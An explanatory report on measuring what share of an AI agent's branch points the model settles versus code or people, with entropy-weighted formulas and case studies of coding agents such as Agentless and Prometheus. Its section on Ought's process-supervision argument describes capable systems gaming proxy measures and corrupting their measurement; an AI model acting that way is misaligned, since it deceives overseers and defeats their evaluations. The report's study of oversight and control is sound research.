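# Measuring how much of an AI agent's control flow is decided by the model

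## What a branch is in an agent system, and why it matters who decides it

An AI agent is a language model inside software that calls the model, carries out the actions it specifies and eventually stops. Agents write and test code, handle customer queries and search the scientific literature, usually over many steps. At many of those steps, the agent could continue in more than one way, such as by searching again or answering, or by reading another file or running the tests. Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps, and a branch point is a place where that order can go more than one way. In ordinary software, programmers write every branch in advance. An agent's builders write some branches in advance and let the model decide others while the system runs. How much they leave to the model varies a great deal between products, and the label "agent" is a poor guide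 to it.

### The parts

Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that the model on its own takes in text and returns text, keeps no memory between calls, contains no loop, and stops after answering one prompt. In each call, the model has only its training and its context to work from. The context is the text that the surrounding software sends it (instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files, and the results of earlier actions).

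The software around the model is the harness. It calls the model, runs the actions, keeps the history and enforces limits. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. A framework, such as LangGraph or CrewAI, is by contrast a library that developers use to build their own agent systems. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding, and found that none imports a general-purpose framework. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of code, consisting of a loop, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

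A model cannot open a file or search the web by itself. Instead, it makes a tool call: it writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments, the harness runs that function, and the result goes into the context for the next model call. A tool may also start a subagent, which is another model instance that works on part of the task in its own context and returns a result. The trace records the model calls, tool calls, results and approvals of one run in sequence. Claude Code keeps a trace by default, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as a plain text file on the user's machine.

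People still use "harness" and "agent" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposed a strict test for a harness with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. A fixed sequence of model calls fails the loop condition, so by this test it has no harness and is not an agent. The wider sense of "harness" is more useful for measurement because it allows the same count to be applied to fixed sequences and loops.

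### Two short programs

The first program, adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, writes an outline, checks it, then writes the document. The developer has decided the steps, so the program is a small fixed pipeline.

```
 1  function write_report(topic):
 2      outline = model("Write an outline on " + topic)
 3      n = count_headings(outline)
 4      if n < 3:                              # BRANCH A: code settles it
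 5          log("outline too short")
 6          return nothing
 7      text = model("Write the report from " + outline)
 8      if word_count(text) > 2000:            # BRANCH B: code settles it
 9          text = first_words(text, 2000)
10      return text
```

The second is a tool-calling loop. The model picks a tool, sees the result and picks again.

```
 1  function run_agent(task):
 2      history = [task]
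 3      repeat up to 50 times:                 # BRANCH C: code settles it
 4          reply = model(history, tools = [search, read_file, run_tests])
 5          if reply has no tool call:         # BRANCH D: model settles it
 6              return reply.text
 7          result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)    # BRANCH E: model settles it
 8          history = history + [reply, result]
 9          if too_long(history): drop_oldest(history)   # BRANCH F: code settles it
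10      return "stopped at the limit"
```

Branches A and D are both "if" statements that inspect something the model wrote. At A, the model wrote an outline, and the code applies a rule that a person chose (three headings) to turn it into a decision, so the model influences the outcome as any input would. At D, the code only reads a decision the model has already made, because the model ends the run by leaving out the tool call. Branch E has no "if" but has three possible outcomes, so measuring control by counting "if" statements would miss the branch with the most outcomes in the program.

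Production systems have much the same structure. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an evaluation of agents, builds the context, calls the model, routes the reply to a tool or to final delivery, collects the result and checks whether the history has grown too long. The loop ends when the model delivers instead of acting. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the open-source OpenCode both run an ordinary "while" loop in which the model chooses each tool.

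The pipeline has three possible paths, because a run can stop at A or pass A and go either way at B. The loop has 1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁵⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible tool sequences, because a run can make from 0 to 50 tool calls, each to one of three tools. This count leaves out the arguments, which are free text.

### Workflows and agents

The usual vocabulary for this contrast comes from *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024. The post defines workflows as systems that orchestrate models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It calls both agentic systems. The definition was needed because, as Willison complained in a blog entry about the post, also titled *Building effective agents*, most people who say "agent" assume everyone else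 shares their meaning.

The distinction is hard to apply to whole systems, even to the examples in the post that introduced it. Anthropic lists routing as a workflow pattern, in which a classifier reads a customer's message and sends it to the refund process or to technical support. If the classifier is a language model, the model decides the most consequential branch in the system. In another workflow pattern, a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand. Similarly, if line 4 of the first program above called the model to judge whether the outline was good enough, the model would decide branch A, but the system would still be a two-step pipeline.

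Real systems also nest one arrangement inside the other. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, finds that many production systems follow a fixed outer sequence but let the model choose its steps within some of the stages. *Workflow vs. Agent* gives the example of a refund system in which a script handles the simple cases and an agent takes over the conversation for the rest. An agent can also contain a fixed workflow, for example when it decides when to book a flight and then hands over to a fixed booking procedure. *Workflow vs. Agent* proposes asking who controls the next action at run time, which works well if one asks it at each branch rather than once for the whole system.

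### What depends on who decides

A person can check a branch in code before anyone runs the program. For branch A, a tester can pass in one outline with two headings and one with three, and see both outcomes without calling the model. Branch E can't be checked this way, because even after the tester runs the agent on a hundred tasks and tabulates its choices, the next task may go differently. The tester still knows in advance that no run makes more than 50 model calls or uses a fourth tool. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), which argues for keeping control flow in ordinary code, says that an agent orchestrated by a model "can do anything but guarantees nothing". That seems too strong for any loop with a call limit and a list of tools, though it is about right for the order of the steps.

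Debugging changes for the same reason. Harrison Chase (2026), in *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do*, describes an agent that sends the same failing request five times and then gives up. The retry code works as written, but the model did not use the error message, and only the trace shows this. Chase has an interest in this conclusion because his company, LangChain, sells a tracing product, but the example holds regardless. A trace contains the reasons the model wrote down, so Chase goes too far when he says that it also records why the agent acted. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterated Decomposition* that nobody can verify from such written reasoning that it was causally necessary for the answer. Traces can also be incomplete. Liu warns that when a harness summarises old history to save space, an auditor may be unable to see what the harness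 changed.

Cost rises with the number of model calls. The pipeline makes at most two, while the loop makes between one and 50 and resends a growing history with each call. Liu cites the agent company Manus, which reports roughly 100 input tokens for every output token (tokens are the units of text that providers bill for). Anthropic's post warns of higher costs and of errors that compound from step to step. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) adds that small variations in a model's output can send two runs down different paths, which makes budgets hard to predict.

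According to Liu, governing a workflow means governing the developer's pipeline, while governing a harness means governing the conditions under which the model may act. A reviewer can approve the ten lines of the first program, but for the second has to check which tools are on the list, which of them need a person's approval and what the limit is, and then keep looking at traces after deployment. Blame is also harder to assign when the model decides. If branch A rejects a good outline, the person who wrote "3" can answer for it. If the model runs the wrong tool at branch E, one person wrote the list of tools and another may have switched off the approval step, but no person picked that tool. Liu finds that developers still prefer workflow-style systems where regulation, audit or business rules impose a fixed order of steps.

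Fixed branches are not always better. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. For example, a programmer who writes a bug-fixing pipeline does not know which files the bug will touch, and a pipeline built on a wrong guess will not fix the bug, even if it is easy to read.

### The early argument for human-written structure

Some alignment researchers gave a deeper reason for wanting people to write the structure. Ought (2022), the research organisation that built the literature-review assistant Elicit, explained it in an essay on supervising process instead of outcomes. Supervising process means breaking a task into steps that people understand and judging each step by whether it is the right thing to do, whereas supervising outcomes means adjusting a system's components according to how well the whole performs on some overall measure.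 Ought compares process supervision to the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

Ought claims two advantages. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, yield no outcome data in time to train on, so a system that needs outcomes cannot learn them well. The second advantage is safety. People cannot write down objectives such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they train on stand-ins that measure whether things look good. As systems grow more capable, they put more of their effort into scoring well on the stand-ins, and eventually they corrupt the measurement if that is the easier way to a high score. A system may avoid this failure if people understand each component's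 role and have built each one on arguments that it will fill that role. Ought calls this "safety by construction", with less of the computation happening inside a black box and more of the intermediate state readable.

Reppert and colleagues, also at Ought, put the idea into practice. They began with a trivial breakdown of a task, compared its output with expert answers, used a trace viewer to find the step that failed, and rewrote it. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and at answering questions about research papers from 38% to 69%. These results come from 2022 models and measure performance, so they do not test the safety claim. The method is still relevant to that claim because, if one model call writes the reasoning and another must answer from that reasoning alone, the reasoning was certainly part of what produced the answer.

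Human-written branches are not enough to support the argument, as Ought's own example of MuZero shows. This game-playing system has a component that looks like a model of the world, but its developers trained all the parts jointly for reward, so the component need not represent anything a person would recognise. Similarly, the steps in a pipeline could stop matching their names if its builders tuned every step to one final score. Ought expected strong pressure to tune systems this way, because end-to-end training can almost always improve any single metric.

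The argument requires that each piece of the task have a role people can understand and check, but people don't have to write every branch. Ought allows the system itself to break down the task as it goes, since decomposition is one more subtask. An agent whose model decides most branches could in principle meet the requirement. A count of those branches shows where to check whether it does, but isn't enough to establish it.

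### Who settled it, and who wrote the options

In an appendix, Reppert and colleagues ask who designs the arrangement of reasoning steps. It may be the developer, the user, the model or some mixture. In their example of a mixture, a developer supplies possible steps and the model chooses among them. The model is then the settler of the branch, meaning whatever picks the next step during the run, which could also be code or a person. The developer is the author, meaning whoever writes the options or the rule for picking among them.

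| Branch | Settler | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the outline has fewer than three headings | Code | A person |
| Stop if the model judges the outline too weak | Model | A person |
| Run a risky command only if the user approves | A person | A person |
| Choose the next tool from a list | Model | A person |
| Follow an "if" in a script the model wrote during the run | Code | Model |

People write the options that the model chooses from in a loop, which is easy to overlook because the model seems to be doing everything. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that an update to the harness can change which tools are available or how the loop ends while the model stays the same. After such an update, the same model is choosing from a different set of options.

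The last row of the table shows the opposite case. A model writes a two-hundred-line script full of conditions and retries, and the harness runs it without calling the model again. Someone who recorded only what settled each branch would attribute nearly all of them to code and report a tightly scripted system, even though the model wrote the script. So a measurer has to record both who settled each branch and who wrote its options.

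## Deciding what to count

In a small customer-support system, for example, a language model reads each incoming ticket and picks one of four queues (billing, technical, sales or complaints), and the code forwards the ticket there. The code then looks up the customer's plan and marks the ticket "priority" if the customer pays and "standard" otherwise. This system has two branch points. For each one, a measurer has to record the settler, the author, when the options became fixed, how many options there were, and anyone who could have overruled the choice.

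| Branch point | Settler | Author | Time of fixing | Options | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which queue? | Model | A person | Before deployment | 4 | Nobody |
| Priority or standard? | Code | A person | Before deployment | 2 | Nobody |

### Filling in the record

The model decides a branch if it was given the options and the code only maps its answer onto one of them. The router that picks a queue passes this test, and the earlier rule about outlines with fewer than three headings fails it. Some branches fall in between. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens to model outputs in 40 open-source agent systems. One of these, the research agent STORM, uses a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt asks for exactly "Yes." or "No.", but the code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase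 "no" or a refusal to answer lets the topic through. The model decides this branch when it gives an ordinary reply, but a default in the code decides it when the reply is unusual, sometimes against the model's answer. The record should mention that default.

Time of fixing means when the options and the rule were set, which can be long before a run reaches the branch. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on agent workflows by whether their structure is settled offline, just before execution or during it. The paper classifies whole workflows, but the same categories work for single branches. "If retrieval fails, retry once" is fixed offline, before deployment, even though nobody knows until run time whether retrieval will fail. A plan that a model drafts for one query is fixed just before execution, and a checking step that the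 model adds after a test fails is fixed during execution.

Models also write agent programs before deployment. In ADAS, one of the systems in that survey, a model proposes whole agent programs, tests them and keeps the good ones. People can read such a program before anyone relies on it, so it seems right to credit its branches to the people who deploy it. The model would then count as the author only of what it writes in live use.

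The number of options depends on how an agent's tools are packaged. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found between 0 and 37 tools that the model could call. One agent may offer a single shell command while another offers separate tools for running commands, tests and a style checker, even though both agents can do the same things. Rombaut therefore also counted categories of capability, such as reading, searching, editing and executing, and compared agents on those. A measurer can use either count but has to say which. When the model fills in free text, as it does with a shell command, the options can't be counted and the entry should be "open".

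For the veto field, it matters who triggers the veto. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints from escalation. At a checkpoint, the workflow always pauses at a set step for a person to approve, reject or correct the output, so the person has a veto whatever the model does. In escalation, the agent pauses only if it judges that it should not go on alone. The model therefore settles a branch first (ask or go on), and the person has a veto only if it asks. A model can also hold a veto. Weng and colleagues found that a model's policy verdict can block a tool call in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An approval is itself a branch point, so it has its own row with the person as settler, and the veto entry in the model's row points to that row.

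### Author against settler

If one sets aside the branches that a person settles during the run, two possible authors and two possible settlers give four combinations.

| | Code settles it | The model settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Retry once if retrieval fails | Send a ticket to one of four queues |
| The model wrote it | Follow each "if" in a plan the model drafted, with no changes allowed | Create a new research subagent, then decide when to call it |

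Ordinary software falls entirely in the top left. The top right contains routers, tool-calling loops, and programs of the kind *LLM-as-Code* recommends, in which a function prompts the model to choose the next stage and branches on the answer, while step limits stay in code.

The bottom-left example comes from *Workflow vs. Agent*, which classifies this kind of plan as a workflow that the AI writes new for each task. If the model is allowed to revise the plan partway through, the revisions belong on the right. A reviewer can check a human-coded branch before deployment, but this kind of plan doesn't exist until the run has begun, so the reviewer needs a saved copy of it.

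*IACT* (2025), a white paper on the design behind the agent service kragent.ai, supplies the example at the bottom right. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar programming library can create a second agent to look up the documentation, and the model decides both what to create and when to call it. People still write the tools, the communication protocol and the general principles, so the model chooses from options that it made out of human-written parts. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that LangChain's *What is an agent?* cites as an extreme case, builds tools, stores them and uses them in later steps. Author and time are separate fields because a tool that Voyager reuses from an earlier run was fixed before the current run, although possibly no person has read it.

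### What existing scales grade

Most published scales give a whole system one grade. *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (Chase, 2024) sets out LangChain's six-level scale, which runs from plain code to an agent that can change its own prompts, tools or code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which scores agents from their source code, reprints the scale in an appendix beside the levels for self-driving cars and medical robots. For the current version, *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) uses three questions: who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides what steps are available. The answers for the six levels are roughly as follows.

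| Rung | Output of a step | Next step | Available steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Code | People |
| Single model call | Model, at one step | Code | People |
| Chain | Model, at several steps | Code | People |
| Router | Model | Model, once | People |
| State machine | Model | Model, in a loop | People |
| Autonomous agent | Model | Model | Model |

Only the "next step" column concerns the settler; "available steps" concerns the author, and "output of a step" concerns content. A system can therefore climb two rungs, from plain code to a chain, while code still picks every next step. The ladder also places a model that writes the options above one that only chooses among them. It therefore has no rung for a system that carries out a model-drafted plan without changes, where the model decides what steps there are and code decides which comes next.

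Hugging Face's *What are agents?* comes closer to grading programs by what decides their control flow. Its levels depend on which programming construct the model's output controls. At the lowest level, the output controls nothing. At higher levels it controls an if/else switch, then a function call or a loop, and finally the launch of another agent or the writing of new code. Each level has a line of sample code that a reader can look for in a real program. The weakness is that the levels depend only on whether a model-controlled construct is present, so a program with one model-controlled loop and forty scripted branches gets the same grade as a program with the loop alone.

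Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, adapted these levels and added a column on who is in control. For a router, people decide how each function works and the system decides when it runs. For a multi-step agent, people decide only which functions exist, and for an agent that writes and runs new code, the column lists the system alone. "Human" covers both users and developers, since the levels track declines in both user input and developer-written code. If a user approves every script the agent writes before it runs, the developers have handed over nearly all their control but the user has handed over very little, and a single column cannot show that difference.

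In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) grade autonomy only by the user's role, with five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues take one example agent through all five roles with the same model, tools and environment, so its level changes while the model's abilities stay the same. Their example of high autonomy is an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. A fully scripted pipeline that nobody watches could also be at the top of this scale, even though a model decides none of its control flow. An approver need not be a person, since they allow one AI agent to be another's user.

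Their proposed test is harder to accept. It starts the agent on a task with no help and adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set score. A weaker model needs more help and so receives a lower level, which means the level depends on capability even though they define it as independent of capability.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also grades people's involvement, with levels of "allowed autonomy" that go from supervision at run time to rules set in advance to delegated authority. Such scales are useful for the veto field but have little bearing on the split between code and model.

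Rombaut's "loop driver" is the published category most similar to the settler field. It records whether the user, the harness or the model decides what happens next. Rombaut classifies nine of the 13 coding agents as model-driven, two as harness-driven and one as user-driven. The last, Prometheus, is a hybrid in which the model picks tools within each stage and code controls the moves between stages. Rombaut calls this arguably the most fundamental distinction between the designs, but it is coarse because each label covers a whole system. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* gives the same label to Codex CLI, OpenCode and Ark, a much smaller research prototype.

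Labeling an agent user-driven, as Rombaut does with Aider, can hide branches that the model decides. Rombaut chose the label because Aider's model has no tools to call and the user picks the files. Weng and colleagues, who may have read a different version, found that when a model reply names a file, Aider adds that file to the conversation. If so, the model decides one branch, which is important because it affects what the model reads next.

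### Two formulas for model share

With a record for every branch point, the simplest summary is a fraction. A loop can pass the same place in the code many times, so the count is of visits to branch points:

```
                          visits to branch points the model settles
model share by count  =  -------------------------------------------
                          visits to all counted branch points
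```

If 100 tickets go through the support system, each reaches one branch that the model decides and one that code decides, so the model decides 100 of 200 branches, or 50%.

This number depends heavily on how the programmer wrote the branches. Suppose the billing queue takes 70 of the tickets and the other three take 10 each. A programmer could replace the four-way router with yes/no questions to the model: is it billing, if not is it technical, and if not is it sales? The model now answers 100 + 30 + 20 = 150 questions, and its share rises to 150/250, or 60%, although every ticket still goes to the same queue.

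Weighting each branch by its entropy removes this problem. Entropy measures, in bits, how widely the outcomes of a branch are spread. If p(i) is the fraction of visits that took option i, then the entropy of branch b is

```
H(b) = − Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)
```

A branch that always goes the same way has 0 bits, an even two-way split has 1 bit, and an even four-way split has 2. The weighted share multiplies each branch's entropy by n(b), its number of visits:

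```
                            Σ n(b) × H(b), over branches the model settles
model share by entropy  =  ------------------------------------------------
                            Σ n(b) × H(b), over all counted branches
```

The router's 70/10/10/10 split has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or 1.36 bits. If half the customers pay, the code branch splits 50/50 and has 1 bit. The model's share of the entropy is therefore 1.36/2.36, or 58%. Rewriting the router as a series of yes/no questions leaves this share unchanged, because the questions also add up to 1.36 bits per ticket.

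The formula assumes the two branches are independent, but they may be related. Suppose all 30 tickets in the small queues come from paying customers, along with 20 of the 70 in billing. The queue then partly predicts the plan, so the code branch adds only 0.60 bits to what the router has already decided. Counting only those added bits raises the model share to 69%. If the code had checked the plan before the model chose a queue, the code branch would keep its full bit, the router would add 0.96 bits, and the model share would be 49%. When branches overlap this much, a measurer should either credit them in the order the run reaches them and state that order, or report the formula's 58% with a warning about the overlap.

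Both versions of model share and the five-field record are new in this report, although the record's time field follows Yue and colleagues. Entropy is an old measure, and Arigbabu (2026) has already applied it to agent traces in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*. Arigbabu computes the entropy of actions, tools and whole sequences of steps, but does not divide any of them between code and model.

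Arigbabu's action entropy would be a poor weight for authority because it pools all the actions in a run. In one of the study's demonstrations, an agent that drafts learning plans took the same five steps in every run. The entropy of its step sequences was therefore 0, but its action entropy was 2.32 bits (log₂ 5), the value for five equally frequent actions. In a set of synthetic traces, a search agent whose path did vary had an action entropy of only 1.78 bits.

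Entropy used to measure the model's share of control flow therefore has to be calculated separately for each branch point. In a loop that visits the same branch repeatedly, the calculation should also take the previous action into account. *AutoTool* (2025) relies on the finding that an agent's next tool is highly predictable from its last one. To save computation, it skips some model calls and picks the tool from a graph of past runs, so code makes the decision at those steps.

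### Why the tasks have to vary

Entropy has to be measured across many different tasks. Sending one ticket to the router 100 times, with everything the model sees held fixed, is inexpensive and easy to control, but it only measures how much the router's answer varies on that ticket. If the router answers "billing" every time, the entropy is zero, even though the model decided the branch each time. A code branch that checks the customer's plan would also score zero, because the plan stays the same. If the router answers "billing" 50 times and "complaints" 50 times, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a line of code that flips a coin.

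Reruns of a fixed state measure consistency, and Arigbabu similarly uses repeated runs under fixed conditions to test robustness. Reruns can also refine the entropy figure. If reruns of single tickets show 0.2 bits of variation on average, then about 1.16 of the router's 1.36 bits reflect differences between tickets and the other 0.2 are chance, though the model chose the branch in either case.

Because entropy depends on the tasks, it can change even when the model's authority does not. In a week when every ticket concerns billing, the router's entropy falls to zero, although it has as much authority as before. Entropy also gives little weight to rare choices. A model that blocks one dangerous command in every hundred has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between priority and standard tickets. A measurer should therefore publish the mix of tasks with the share,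 and give the count alongside the entropy so that rare branches remain visible.

### Content without branches

A model can decide none of a program's branches and still produce the output that matters. The report-writing pipeline in the previous section has a model share of zero because code decides both of its branches, but the model writes the outline and every sentence of the report. If a reader acts on a false statement in the report, it hardly matters that code decided where to cut the text. TradingAgents, a finance system that Weng and colleagues examined, turns prices in a model's reply into the fields of a trade. The program can follow the same path whether the price is sensible or absurd.

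Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where the 40 systems call a model, split the replies into 917 separate outputs, and followed each one through the code. They found that 48% can reach control flow or get executed as code. The other 52% supply content (text for a user, data for the program, or context for another model call). The study included only systems in which a model takes part in decisions, so the share of outputs that only supply content is probably higher in AI software at large. The two roles are hard to separate by call, because 22% of the call sites produce both kinds of output. For example, one call in TradingAgents selects tools and also writes a report for later agents.

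Some model outputs are first used as content but affect control flow later. When Weng and colleagues also counted outputs that reach a decision through another model's prompt, the figure rose from 48% to 54%. All these figures describe what an output can reach in the source code. They don't measure how often a run gets there, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a different output would have changed the result.

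Weng and colleagues found that 71% of the outputs go only to the program or to other models, so no user sees them before they take effect. This weakens the defense of model share that people can read content before they use it, whereas a branch takes effect at once. That argument does hold for outputs a person reads first, such as a report.

Model share covers the route that a run takes and leaves out what the model writes along the way, including the arguments of its tool calls. Including that content would require a common unit for a choice of queue, a price and a page of text. Bits would not work, because text would swamp the routing decisions. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a single 500-letter reply would count for more than both branches of the support system over all 100 tickets, which total 236 bits. Excluding content leaves out the most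 for an agent whose only tool is a shell. At each turn its model can either call the tool or stop, and nearly everything the agent does depends on the text of the command.

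## Counting branches in fixed pipelines and tool-calling loops

Four open-source coding agents cover most of the range between a script and a free loop. Each takes a bug report and the project's source code and produces a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the bug. Their developers tested them on SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check the fix. Two of them, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they are simple enough to mark branch by branch.

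### Agentless

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built their pipeline as an objection to agents. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, they complained, which made it hard to find the turn where it went wrong. In Agentless the model never picks the next stage. The version that Rombaut read consists of ten stages, run as separate scripts that pass their results along in files on disk. With some detail left out, a run in the 2024 design goes like this:

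```
 1  files     = model ranks suspicious files; code merges in search results, keeps 3
 2  parts     = model names the classes and functions to look at
 3  places    = model names the locations to edit            (4 samples)
 4  patches   = model writes 10 patches for each sample      (40 patches)
 5  tests     = model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug
 6  new_test  = most common test that prints "Issue reproduced" on the old code
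 7  old_tests = existing tests that pass, minus those the model says to skip
 8  keep the patches that fail the fewest old_tests
 9  if new_test exists:                                # BRANCH G: code settles it
10      if any patch makes it print "Issue resolved":  # BRANCH H: code settles it
11          keep only those patches
12  submit the most common patch
```

The model chooses files at line 1, but line 2 runs next whichever files it chooses, so this is a choice of content, like the arguments of a tool call. Line 7 is less clear, because if every existing test counted as a separate step, the model would decide a run-or-skip branch for each one, and a project with a thousand tests would look model-controlled. Anyone measuring the model's share therefore has to state how large a step is. If each line of the listing is one step, the run has two branches, code decides both, and the model's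 share is zero.

The majority vote at line 12 is also a choice of content, since every run submits something. Code strips comments and spacing from the patches and picks the one that occurs most often. The model writes the patches but never compares them.

At branch G, Xia and colleagues got a usable reproduction test for 213 of 300 bugs, which gives the branch an entropy of 0.87 bits. Code decides branch H, but the model wrote part of the rule during the run, because it wrote the test, including the condition that decides which message the test prints. When Xia and colleagues applied the human developers' own fixes, only 94 of the 213 tests printed "Issue resolved", so the model's rule would have rejected a correct patch for the other 119 bugs. The fallback at H helps when no patch passes the test, but not when the test accepts a wrong patch and rejects a correct one.

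A count of branches also doesn't show that Agentless has no path back to earlier steps. *PatchPilot* (2025), which calls this kind of fixed pipeline "human-based planning", points out that Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis or patches when they fail validation.

Searching Agentless's source code for tool calls would give a misleading picture of how much the model decides. Rombaut found that when Agentless runs on Anthropic's models, the model calls an editing tool, but every call gets the same canned reply that the edit succeeded. The code collects the calls and applies the edits later, so the tool call is only a convenient format for the patch. A loop around these calls allows up to ten rounds. If the loop ends when the model stops calling the tool, as such loops usually do, the model decides only the number of editing rounds within that limit.

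Fixed pipelines of this kind are still used in model training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses a version of Agentless with simpler localization for its bug-fixing tasks. Because the order of the stages is fixed, training can focus on the stage that writes the patch.

### AutoCodeRover

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) also fixes the order of the phases, with search before patching, but lets the model direct the search. In each round, the model picks from seven search functions, such as finding a class or finding a method within a file. Code runs the searches, and then the harness prompts the model to judge whether the results so far are enough to understand the bug. If they aren't, another round begins, up to ten in total. A second model instance then writes the patch, with up to three attempts to produce one that has the right format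 and applies cleanly.

Their worked example is a request for a clearer error message in Django, a web framework. In the first round, the model looked up two classes and a method it expected them to have. One class did not have that method, but the results revealed two others, which the model looked up in the second round. It then decided that it had enough information. The model settled four branches in this search because it chose what to look up in each round and whether to continue after each round.

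The later code that Rombaut read allows 15 rounds and adds an optional stage that writes a test to reproduce the bug. Unusually, the searching model describes its searches in ordinary prose, and a second model call turns the description into a structured request. If the second call misinterprets the description, the search that runs is not the one the searching model chose. A measurer should record the search that ran and note that two model calls determined it.

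Xia and colleagues describe a successor, SpecRover, that also writes reproduction tests but uses a model to judge whether a test is correct. In Agentless, code makes that judgment by running the test and reading the printed message. Developers can therefore have either code or a model decide the same branch ("did we reproduce the bug?"), and readers can't tell which from the name of the stage.

### Prometheus and graph frameworks

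Prometheus uses LangGraph, a framework in which developers define an agent's control flow as a graph. Each node is a function that does part of the work, and the edges are the permitted moves between nodes. Some edges always lead to the same node. A conditional edge runs a short routing function, which reads the saved state of the run and returns the name of the next node. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) lists retries and escalation as common uses of conditional edges, along with nodes that pause the run for outside review. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a broader shift toward such designs, in which developers specify the transitions and models make the local decisions.

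But a conditional edge can also carry out a decision by the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a routing function that reads both the model's last message and a counter. A function of that kind might look like this:

```
function next_node(state):
    if state.iteration >= 10:              return "write_up"   # code settles it
    if state.last_message has a tool call: return "tools"      # model settles it
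    return "write_up"                                          # model settles it
```

The record needs two rows for the single fork in this graph's diagram, because either the model's choice or the counter can send a run to "write_up".

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prometheus*, describe a system with several such forks.

| Branch | What the code reads | Settler |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a bug, a feature request or a refactoring? | A model's label | Model |
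| Search the project, or reuse earlier results? | A similarity score | Code |
| Which search to run next, and when to stop | The model's tool calls | Model |
| Did the test reproduce the bug? | A model's verdict on the output | Model |
| Does the patch pass the selected tests? | Test results | Code |
| Is the retry budget used up? | A counter | Code |

Rombaut's example of a move that code controls is the edge that checks whether Prometheus reproduced the bug. Developers wrote that edge, but according to Pan and colleagues, a model reads the test output and decides whether the bug appeared, and the edge only follows that decision. By the test used for the ticket router, the model settles this branch, though anyone who read the edge without tracing its input would wrongly credit the code. If the model decides that the bug appeared, Prometheus refines a patch until it passes the reproduction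 test. Otherwise, it generates several patches and chooses among them.

The reuse branch takes decisions away from the model as a run goes on. Prometheus stores what it finds, and when a new query is similar enough to a stored one, code returns the stored result instead of starting the model's search. In a trial on 50 issues, this memory cut the cost of model calls by 45%, so code probably reuses stored results often.

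Prometheus also uses a majority vote, but unlike in Agentless, a model casts the votes. Rombaut found that Prometheus shows the model the candidate patches up to ten times, asks for the best one each time, and stops early once no other patch can catch up with the leader. The model therefore chooses the patch, and code counts the votes.

Graphs make measurement easier because a reviewer can list every permitted move between nodes before anything runs. In Prometheus, a list that covers only the top level would be incomplete, because graphs are nested at least four deep and many nodes contain a tool-calling loop. The model's options also change from node to node. It has five tools in the node that edits files, but can only run commands in the node that verifies a fix.

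### mini-swe-agent and the ReAct loop

The loop inside those nodes is called ReAct, short for "reason and act", a tool-calling loop in which the model also writes a thought before each action. Rombaut credits it to a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues, and seven of his 13 agents use it as their main structure. Ark, the small research agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, is instructed in its system prompt to write exactly one thought and one action per reply. Only the action determines which branch is taken. The thought is content, although it stays in the reply and may influence what the model does next.

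mini-swe-agent is a ReAct loop with almost nothing added. Its one tool is a shell, which runs each command in a fresh process. The documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* advises users who want it to do something specific, such as opening a pull request (a proposed code change), to tell the model to work it out instead of programming the feature. This amounts to a policy of moving branches from code to the model. The team behind SWE-agent, an older and larger coding agent, released mini-swe-agent as a minimal reference version, and its documentation now recommends it as the default choice.

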